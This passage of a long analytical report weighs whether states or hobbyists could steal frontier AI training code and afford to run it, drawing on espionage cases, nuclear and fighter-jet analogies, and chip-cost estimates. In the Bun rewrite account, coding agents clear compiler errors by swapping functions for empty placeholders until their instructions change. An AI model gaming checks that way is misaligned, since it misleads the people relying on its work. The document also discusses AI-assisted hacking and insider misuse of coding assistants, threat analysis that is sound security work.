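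The third case is a dispute between two American companies. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left xAI. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate its secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She dismissed it with prejudice (Chen, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, 2026), so xAI cannot bring the same claim again. The ruling did not settle whether Li took anything, and xAI has sued him separately over that. Neither suit depends on whether a foreign state was involved.

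### Why so few known thefts prove little

These cases became public because a company or prosecutor went to court or somebody talked to a newspaper. A successful operation by a good intelligence service is unlikely to come out in any of these ways. The owner may never notice the copying, and a company that does find out may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year. A trained spy would probably also be more careful than Ding, who moved the files to a personal account with the company he was stealing from.

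Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by the advanced groups behind such attacks go undiscovered for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study in which the software flaws attackers discovered stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years before someone else publicly disclosed them.

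Exposure took longer in the atomic case. The MAUD report reached Moscow in 1941, but the British press did not name John Cairncross, who probably leaked it, as a Soviet spy until 38 years later.

A short calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen a leading company's code, and that such a theft would have become public by now one time in five. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate from 50% to

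(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

If four in five thefts became public, the estimate would fall to about 17%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how well states hide their thefts, which people outside government can only guess at.

The lack of known cases is no better as evidence that states steal everything, because treating it as a sign of their skill makes the claim impossible to test. Better evidence that states can steal a leading company's AI code comes from breaches of comparable targets and the judgment of people who have worked on such operations. Neither shows that a state has already done so.

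### What the companies defend against

AI companies cannot describe their defences in full without helping attackers, so outsiders have to rely on general statements. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. The controls were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. At that level of protection, Anthropic did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. This is roughly a claim to hold off attackers in RAND's OC3 category, and it leaves open whether a state could steal the weights.

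Outside assessments are not much more specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already have many of the protections in the two lowest levels, but they did not inspect anyone's systems. They consider level 3 achievable for an ordinary company, since defence contractors already accept similar restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 would require a company to work differently, with shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel, and some of this may be impossible without a government's help.

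A company also cannot reach the upper security levels quickly. Secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange, so a company that waits for proof that a state is trying to steal its code will probably start too late.

Strong protection for weights does not guarantee strong protection for code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2, because it thinks thieves will go for the weights. This may be sensible spending, because stolen weights are useful at once. But a thief who wants the insights would face defences designed to stop one skilled person with $10,000. A company's announcement about the security of its models is therefore weak evidence of how hard its code is to steal.

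### Hackers with AI help

RAND based its classes on the assumption that skill comes from people, and skilled people are expensive. AI systems that can hack weaken this assumption. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require a human expert with up to ten years' experience. Later and stronger models should do at least as well.

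RAND estimates that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using an unknown flaw in a company's software, while ten professionals have a 60 to 80% chance. If an AI system could do the professionals' work for a few thousand dollars of computing time, a hobbyist's chance would rise towards theirs. RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as liable to change very quickly, including tricking employees and cracking passwords. These are also among the easiest attacks to automate, because a program can write a thousand convincing messages as easily as one.

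Other methods depend less on skill with computers. Getting an agent hired has a score of 1 for every class below OC4, and a hacking system does not supply a loyal recruit, years of patience, or the network of hijacked machines and false identities that criminal groups build over time. Test results also come from controlled exercises, in which nobody may be watching for an intruder. A real company has staff who look for unusual activity, and one mistake can alert them.

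Defenders can use the same systems to search their own software for flaws before a thief does, and they have the advantage of being able to read all the source code. But they must also repair what they find, including flaws in products they buy from others, while a thief may need only one unrepaired flaw. Which side gains more will probably vary by company, and the companies slowest to repair their systems will be the most exposed.

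An intelligence service could also exploit the AI tools inside a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of the company's programs might show an employee work from a project that the employee has no permission to see. A large stolen collection is hard to use because it needs sorting, and an insider could get help with that by asking the assistant which methods matter and where to find them. At level 4, the framework bans assistants that run outside the company's own machines, which makes work somewhat harder for everyone who writes code with them.

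In the invented figures used earlier, if AI help raised the hobbyist's chance of stealing the code from 2% to 20%, the chance of completing all five steps would still be only one in 200,000. But a hobbyist who cannot pay for training could sell the code to someone who can.

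## Whether the thief can make stolen code work

A thief or buyer has to run the code on unfamiliar machines without help from the people who wrote it. In Yudkowsky's scenario this is trivial, because the thieves only have to raise a number in a program and restart it. In the best-studied thefts of weapons designs, copying took years even with excellent documents. But software differs from a bomb in ways that favour a thief, and AI systems can now do much of the work of converting a large program.

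### What training code depends on

Engineers fit a training program closely to the machines it runs on. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large grids of numbers. To do this quickly, engineers write kernels, short routines that suit one chip's memory and arithmetic units. For chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier, they mostly write kernels in Nvidia's own programming system, CUDA, which other makers' chips cannot run directly.

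A leading model is too big for one chip, so the code divides the model and its training data among thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step. The best way to divide the work depends on each chip's memory and the network's speed, so a division that suits one data centre may leave the chips in another waiting for each other's results.

The thief also needs data. A developer's data pipeline filters raw text, removes duplicates and mixes sources in chosen proportions. The pipeline's code shows how the developer prepared its data, but the thief still has to collect and process the raw text.

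Training also depends on settings that developers find by trial, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the model may stop learning. The stolen files probably include the values the company chose, which saves a lot of work if the thief repeats the same run on similar machines. A larger run usually needs new settings and a new division of the work, so the thief would have to do more than edit one number to raise the bound on Yudkowsky's loop.

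Finally, somebody has to keep the training run going. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a failure every four to five hours. Developers save copies of the half-trained model and restart from the latest one, and software can do most of that automatically. Sudden jumps in the model's error rate are harder to handle. The staff must decide whether to wait, return to an earlier copy, skip some of the data or lower the learning rate, and a bad decision can waste days of work by thousands of chips. People mostly learn to make these decisions through experience.

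### Moving to another maker's chips

A thief with the same kind of chips as the victim avoids part of this work. American export controls may leave a Chinese thief without enough of those chips, so the thief may need to adapt the code to run on another maker's. The table lists the main tasks.

| Part of the system | What the thief must do | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Usually make small changes, if the new chips support the same general-purpose software | The program stops at once |
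| Kernels | Rewrite them and tune them for the new chip | Wrong results in a short test, or slow running |
| Communication between chips | Replace the software and divide the work again | The run freezes, or chips sit idle |
| Number formats | Find substitutes for formats the new chip lacks, and check the rounding | Training may become unstable, perhaps weeks later |
| Settings | Repeat the small trials | The model learns slowly or stops learning |
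| Data pipeline | Rebuild the storage and obtain the data | A worse model, with no error message |

Even correctly converted code can be expensive to use if it runs slowly. If the original code used 40% of its chips' theoretical speed and the converted code uses 20%, the thief needs twice as many equally fast chips, or twice as long, for the same training run.

### Copying the Trinity bomb

Historians of nuclear weapons have studied the same problem. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* includes definitions from Spinardi and MacKenzie, two sociologists of technology. They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Code is explicit, but the skill of fixing a failing run is largely tacit.

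MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that building a nuclear bomb depends on both explicit and tacit knowledge. They concluded that if every designer retired without training a successor, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it, even with the documents.

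The Soviet bomb is Mackenzie and Spinardi's best-known case. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test at the Trinity site. A second spy supplied the design independently, which reassured the Soviets that it was not a trick. Their physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. It still took them four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to the pair's newspaper article about their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

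Historians generally think spying brought the Soviet bomb forward, but that the country would have built one within a few years anyway. Spying did not save more time mainly because the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. They had to find uranium, build reactors and chemical plants, and train thousands of people to run them, in a country that the war had devastated. The stolen design did suit the ore they had. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the ore left for the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium. A uranium bomb, though simpler, would have taken them longer and cost more.

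The four years therefore include time spent building an industry as well as learning a skill, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Other cases, such as Britain's, help a little. Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet its copy of the Trinity bomb also took longer than the original and came out noticeably different. But like the Soviets, the British needed their own plutonium.

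The designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952, had enough material and could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two test devices still fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The failures may partly reflect the designers' ambition, since they chose new materials and techniques instead of copying a proven bomb.

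Pakistan's nuclear programme comes closest to a clean test of how much it helps to be given a weapon's design. China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up the programme. Dennis warns that this account relies on news reports.

He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it will cause more early failures, raise the programme's cost and delay it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

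### When the stolen thing is a program

Bomb designers also write large programs, which they call codes, to simulate nuclear explosions. By 1995 an American code could be a million lines long. These programs resemble stolen AI code more closely than a blueprint does, since a spy can copy them exactly and run them on another computer. But the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the codes did not replace human judgement.

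According to Dennis, between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the codes' predictions rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often satisfied if a result came within 25 per cent of the forecast, so they had to know when to trust the codes. It took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill.

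AI developers are in a similar position when they use small training runs to predict the result of a large one. But they can do small runs every day, while weapons designers could test only occasionally, and the United States has carried out no explosive tests since the 1990s. An AI engineer with chips to practise on can therefore gain experience much faster.

Tacit knowledge also matters less as people build it into equipment. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone who had trained with its inventor in Berkeley, despite the many papers his group had published. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by PCR, but now they buy a machine that does it. Similarly, free software now does many of the AI training jobs that a developer's own engineers once had to work out, so a thief needs less skill for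 an ordinary training run than for one at the largest scale anyone has tried.

### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that knowledge is a weaker barrier than the Soviet case implies. In 1964 managers at Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without secret information, to find out whether a small country could do it. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists could use unclassified publications and the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression wouldn't give them hints.

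The physicists could have designed a simple uranium bomb sooner, but chose a harder plutonium design because it interested them more and had more potential. They finished in about three years, with three person-years of work. The experiment's editor, the weapons designer James Frank, told them their bomb would have worked, with an explosive force of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) indicate that a machine shop could have built the device from their report.

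Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff. Comparing the newcomers with Los Alamos overstates their achievement, because they built nothing. Unlike their predecessors, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on explosives and nuclear physics. They were unusually able as well. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

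The material would have cost much more than the design. The experiment's estimate was $60 million for a reactor and plants to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium, plus about $10 million a year to run them. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) adds that the builders would also have to cast explosives, shape the parts and assemble the bomb without being killed.

A state that steals AI code is better placed than these physicists were, because it has a working design and probably many more people. A hobbyist may also understand the code eventually, with the help of published research. But both then face the problem of getting enough chips, much as bomb builders have to get plutonium.

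### Why China's copies lagged

Modern weapons may be harder to copy than the bombs of the 1940s. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought, but a century later China was still struggling to make its jet fighters the equal of America's. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued that complexity explains the difference. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its makers learn much of what they need through long trial and error, and an imitator has to repeat much of it.

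*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) argues that the United States still had no rival in stealth, the art of making aircraft hard for radar to detect, even though China had advantages that should have made stealth easy to develop. A Soviet physicist had published the underlying science in 1962, American engineering professors had written about it since the 1980s, and China had examined the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in the 1990s. Chinese spies then spent years collecting American secrets.

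Jet engines are a similar case. China bought British engine technology in the 1970s and got Russian help after the Soviet Union collapsed, but CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* describes the country's long effort to make its own military jet engines as a mixed success.

This evidence is limited to a few weapons, and China has pulled ahead of the United States in others. Trimble notes in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* that since 2015 China has fielded an air-to-air missile with a longer range than America's best and beaten the United States to a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon. These successes may not have depended on theft, but they show that a country that copies weapons can go on to develop new ones.

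Gilli and Gilli also judge copies by a demanding standard, because a fighter jet slightly worse than its opponent may lose. A thief who only wants AI code for help with a biological weapon doesn't have to match an opponent, so a much weaker copy could be enough.

### What East Germany gained

We can't tell much from a single weapon about how much theft helps on average. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, could measure this average effect because the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service survived. The records contain 189,725 items that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They used keywords in the records to assign each item to an industry, then tested whether industries that received more stolen information went on to narrow their productivity gap with West Germany, allowing for each side's own research and the initial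 gap.

The industries did narrow the gap with West Germany. The economists measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. If East Germany had reached 40 per cent of the Western level, for example, it would have been at about 35 per cent without its spies.

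The spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. To check, the economists ran one test using only information from informants who were already active when the period began, and another looking at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main method.

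A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gain, which fits the earlier point that a thief has to find the few methods that matter. The gains were also largest in industries already close to the Western level, which presumably had the people and machines to use what they received. If the same holds for AI, stolen code would help a strong rival laboratory most and a hobbyist least.

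Theft also tended to replace East Germany's own research, and the historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that scientists need. Even with its spies, East Germany remained far behind. Its productivity gap in electronics was 416% in 1989, compared with an estimated 562% without espionage, according to the 2017 version, whose figures differ from the published ones.

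### How far AI code resembles these cases

Code is much easier to reproduce than a jet engine. A thief with an engine's blueprint still has to make every part, and a slightly wrong alloy can ruin the result. Stolen code is an exact copy that the thief can run the same day if the right machines are available. The thief can also test a small version cheaply, change one thing and try again. Soviet physicists could not quickly build a small atomic bomb to check whether they had understood Fuchs's notes.

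The larger the run, the more it resembles an industrial project. Thousands of chips, a fast network, a power supply and a cooling system have to work together for months, and some faults appear only when they run together for that long. The experience of the victim's engineers is hardest to replace at this scale. A state can hire some of these engineers, as physicists hired Berkeley graduates to build cyclotrons, and a rich company can do so legally. A thief who is an employee of the victim brings some of that experience.

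Getting stolen code to work seems more likely to delay a state than to stop it. The state probably already has engineers who have trained large models, and they are the people best able to use the code, though they also need it least. A hobbyist who has trained only small models may get the code to start but be unable to finish a large training run.

### The Claude Code leak

A company's AI code can spread quickly once it leaks. On 31 March 2026 Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The latest version included a source map, a file that lets programmers turn compressed code back into readable code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. People had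 made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

The leak was an accident, not a theft. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic had also accidentally revealed an upcoming model called Mythos days earlier.

The leak contained about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The code ran Claude Code's command-line interface and its orchestration layer, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code source* (2026). The orchestration layer coordinates work between the user's computer and the model. For instance, it sends the model a request and then makes the file changes the model returns. Neither part trains a model, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

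Developers quickly analyzed the code and found signs of features that Anthropic had not released. A competitor could use the code to learn how to build a better assistant around its own model, but someone without access to any model could do almost nothing with it.

The episode shows that leaked code can reach amateurs within hours and that nobody can then retrieve it. But the episode is poor evidence on whether amateurs could use stolen training code, because the leaked program was designed to run on ordinary computers.

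### Eleven days to convert half a million lines

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, are the latest challenge to the idea of an absorption barrier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using them to convert Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days, as the only engineer, for about $165,000 at the model's list price.

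Sumner first spent three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out rules for translating the old language, Zig, into the new one, Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file and two others looked for faults in the result. The first complete translation produced about 16,000 error messages from the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. At one point the copies were clearing these errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, until he changed their instructions. They then worked through Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, until every test passed on six kinds of computer.

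Sumner has a stake in this account, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. His figure for human engineers is also a guess. But people outside the company can check that the result works. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 of the new Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the converted program now runs on a great many computers.

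A thief who has to move AI code between chips could use the same approach for the first jobs in the table. An agent can rewrite a kernel and check whether the new version gives the same results as the original on the same inputs. Agents can also explain unfamiliar code, which would help a thief who cannot ask the people who wrote it. A conversion the size of Bun's would cost about $165,000, which a well-funded hobbyist could afford.

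But a thief would lack two things Sumner had. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so he knew what the program should do and could tell when the agents were going wrong. He also had an exhaustive set of tests that did not depend on the programming language. Stolen training code may include tests for its parts, but no quick test can show that months of training will produce a good model. The best substitute would be the logs of the original run, which record the model's error throughout training, so a well-informed thief would try to steal those too.

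Even Bun's tests missed some faults. Sumner counted 19 that the conversion introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. The program passed every test, then failed on some users' large projects because it could hold only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million. A similar mistake in training code might be harmless on ten chips but spoil a run on ten thousand.

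The choice of agent could also expose the thief. The strongest agents run on their developers' servers, so using one would mean sending the stolen code to an AI company, perhaps the one it came from. A careful thief would use a weaker model on private machines.

Suppose agents raise the state's chance of making the code work from 0.6 to 0.9 and the hobbyist's from 0.1 to 0.5, with the other invented figures used earlier unchanged. The state's overall chance would rise from 15% to about 23%. The hobbyist's would rise fivefold, but only to one in 400,000.

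The agents also cannot make a large test cheap. Bun's compiler finds a mistake in minutes on one computer, but a fault in training code might show up only after three days on 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, finding it would cost $144,000, nearly as much as the whole conversion of Bun. Ten such faults would cost $1.44 million, more than most hobbyists have.

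## What it costs to train a model from stolen code

Even $1.44 million of debugging is small compared with the cost of the final training run, the long run that produces the finished model. Developers rarely publish this cost, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them.

### The sum for one run

The cost of a run is its training compute, divided by the useful operations one chip performs in an hour, times the price of a chip-hour:

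cost = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used this formula to estimate what two Chinese AI companies spent on the final runs for their released models. The formula counts only useful operations, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a number format common in training. In a well-run job it might average 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 40% utilisation.

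In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour, the usual H100 rent in 2024, repeating it would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours

347 million × $2 ≈ $694 million

Finishing in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips running day and night.

H100 rents have gone up since then. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 the run costs about $950 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many analysts had expected rents to fall as better chips arrived.

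Newer chips don't make the run any cheaper at current rents. Nvidia's B300 does roughly 2.3 times as much of this arithmetic as an H100, but it rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that price, the work an H100 does in an hour costs about $3.10 on a B300.

### Which assumptions matter most

The first row of the table uses the assumptions above, and each other row changes one of them. All rows use the October price of $2.74.

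| Assumption | Chip-hours | Cost | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about 40% utilisation | 347 million | $950 million | 161,000 |
| 35% utilisation | 401 million | $1.1 billion | 186,000 |
| 15% utilisation | 936 million | $2.6 billion | 433,000 |
| A run one tenth the size | 35 million | $95 million | 16,000 |
| A run five times the size | 1.7 billion | $4.8 billion | 804,000 |

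Denain and Wu assumed the 15 to 35% range for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts, uses chips less efficiently because they spend much of the time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5 to 20% for it in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, so the figure is little better than a guess. If half the operations in the Grok-sized run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the run would cost two and a half times as much, or about $2.4 billion.

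The size of the run is even more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so somebody has probably done a bigger run than Grok 4's without publishing its size. But compute does not increase with every new model. According to Epoch, the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

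Nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs. A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon might need much less than the largest training run, while one able to escape human control might need much more. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls each year as methods improve, so these figures apply only to late 2026.

### The hobbyist's budget

At $2 an hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Grok-sized run would take about 70,000 times that much compute, or about 95,000 times what $10,000 buys at October's price.

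A hobbyist with $500,000 could buy 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still too little by a factor of 1,900. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even the bottom of that range is about four times what $500,000 buys.

A hobbyist couldn't afford the training run even under more favorable assumptions. If a dangerous model needed only a tenth of the compute and the chips worked twice as efficiently, the richer hobbyist would still need 95 times as much money. The invented figures used earlier included a one in a thousand chance of paying for training, which is too high for a run of this size. Hobbyists could pool their money, but under the original assumptions it would take 1,900 people with $500,000 each, and a group with that much money is effectively a well-funded company.

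### Spending beyond the final run

A developer spends far more on research than on the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

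The total is approximate because it comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year had ended. The documents also spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

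| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for a $950 million run at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.9 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.7 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.2 billion |

A thief probably avoids most of the extra spending. A developer learns from failed experiments which choices work, and the stolen code and settings already contain those choices. Part of the money also went toward future models that the thief has no use for. A thief who repeats the same run on the same kind of chips needs only enough tests to confirm that the copy works.

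The Chinese figures support this only weakly. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies trailing the leaders can learn from them, skip many experiments, and so spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that reasoning, but Z.ai's do not. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, although that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the video research from the total. Both companies could read the leaders' papers and study their products, yet both spent more than three quarters of their research computing outside final runs. They were designing their own models, though, and a thief who only wants to repeat somebody else's run should need less computing beyond the final run.

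The formula also leaves out staff and data. Paying 200 engineers $500,000 each for a year would add $100 million. The thief can collect much of the raw text from the web, but would have to pay experts to write examples for the later stages of training, or steal those too. If trial runs cost half as much as the final one, a reasonable guess is that a competent thief with suitable chips would spend $1.5 billion to $2 billion. A developer that spends as OpenAI did would need nearly $10 billion.

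### Renting for 90 days, or buying

This is an ordinary sum for a rich state. France, for example, spends more than €50 billion a year on defence. The most capable class of attacker RAND describes can spend $1 billion on a single operation, and a state willing to spend that much to steal the code can probably afford the training too.

The leading AI companies also have far more chips than the run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had the least of the five developers listed, the equivalent of 615,000. In principle, all of OpenAI's chips together could do the Grok-sized run in just over eight days.

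But a newcomer cannot simply rent 160,000 chips for 90 days. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Most large providers want a contract of at least a year, and the biggest deals last four or five years, sometimes with more than 20% paid in advance. A one-year contract for 160,000 H100s at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost about $3.8 billion. The thief might recover some of this by subletting the chips after the run, as some customers already do.

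Buying costs more at first than renting. The largest data centre Epoch knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At the same ratio, a data centre with the computing power of 160,000 H100s would cost about $8 billion and use 250 megawatts. The owner could use it for years, both for more training runs and for running the finished model.

### The American rule of November 2026

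A state with enough money may still be unable to get the chips, because the United States restricts their sale. Since October 2022 it has progressively tightened controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting time on such chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because nothing was shipped to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

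BIS closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in, or owned from, certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

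The Grok-sized run needs 214 times as many chips as the limit allows. But the 750 H100s it does allow could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, close to the bottom of Epoch's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. A Chinese company willing to wait a year could therefore rent enough chips to train a model of that size without its provider needing a licence.

Splitting a larger run among many providers would be harder, because their chips would have to be connected, and BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. A front company would have to hide its owners, since data centres must now check who controls their customers. Hiring someone else to do the training would not avoid the rule, because it covers intermediaries that train models for restricted companies, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing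 Power* reports.

It is still unclear how well this will work. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. BIS also says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. But the market reacted at once. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October.

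### China

China can afford the run many times over but cannot easily buy the chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report in which three resellers put the price of a server with eight B300s at about $3 million. Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Matching 160,000 H100s would take about 8,700 of these servers, costing $26 billion at the Chinese price and $7 billion to $10 billion at the American one.

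Beijing could afford $26 billion, but it could hardly get 8,700 servers from smugglers. Resellers told the newspaper that deliveries were taking several weeks or longer, and one in Shenzhen had been out of B300s for a long time.

Chips are also scarce in China's rental market. In September 2026 the highest rent for an H100 around Shanghai was 15.1 yuan an hour, or roughly $2.10, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. This is no more than customers pay elsewhere, but one customer who offered 15% above the top monthly rate still couldn't find a supplier. Supply was tight enough that an order for 16 servers, or 128 chips, was newsworthy.

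The government could also requisition chips that Chinese companies already own and add Chinese-made ones. The companies would have to set aside their own work for months. Huawei's chips would need the conversion work described earlier, and would probably run the stolen code less efficiently at first. If utilisation fell to 15%, the run would need the equivalent of 433,000 H100s. China can probably assemble enough chips this way for a run of Grok 4's size, because its companies already train large models, but the figures here are not enough to confirm it. The controls seem more likely to make the run slower and more expensive than to prevent it.

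### A middle power such as France

France has less money than China but faces fewer obstacles. The November rule doesn't restrict French companies, so they can buy American chips or rent them anywhere. They may also benefit from the rule, since data centres that lost Chinese customers have capacity to sell. France could supply the 250 megawatts without much difficulty, because it normally exports electricity and its smallest nuclear reactors each produce about 900 megawatts.

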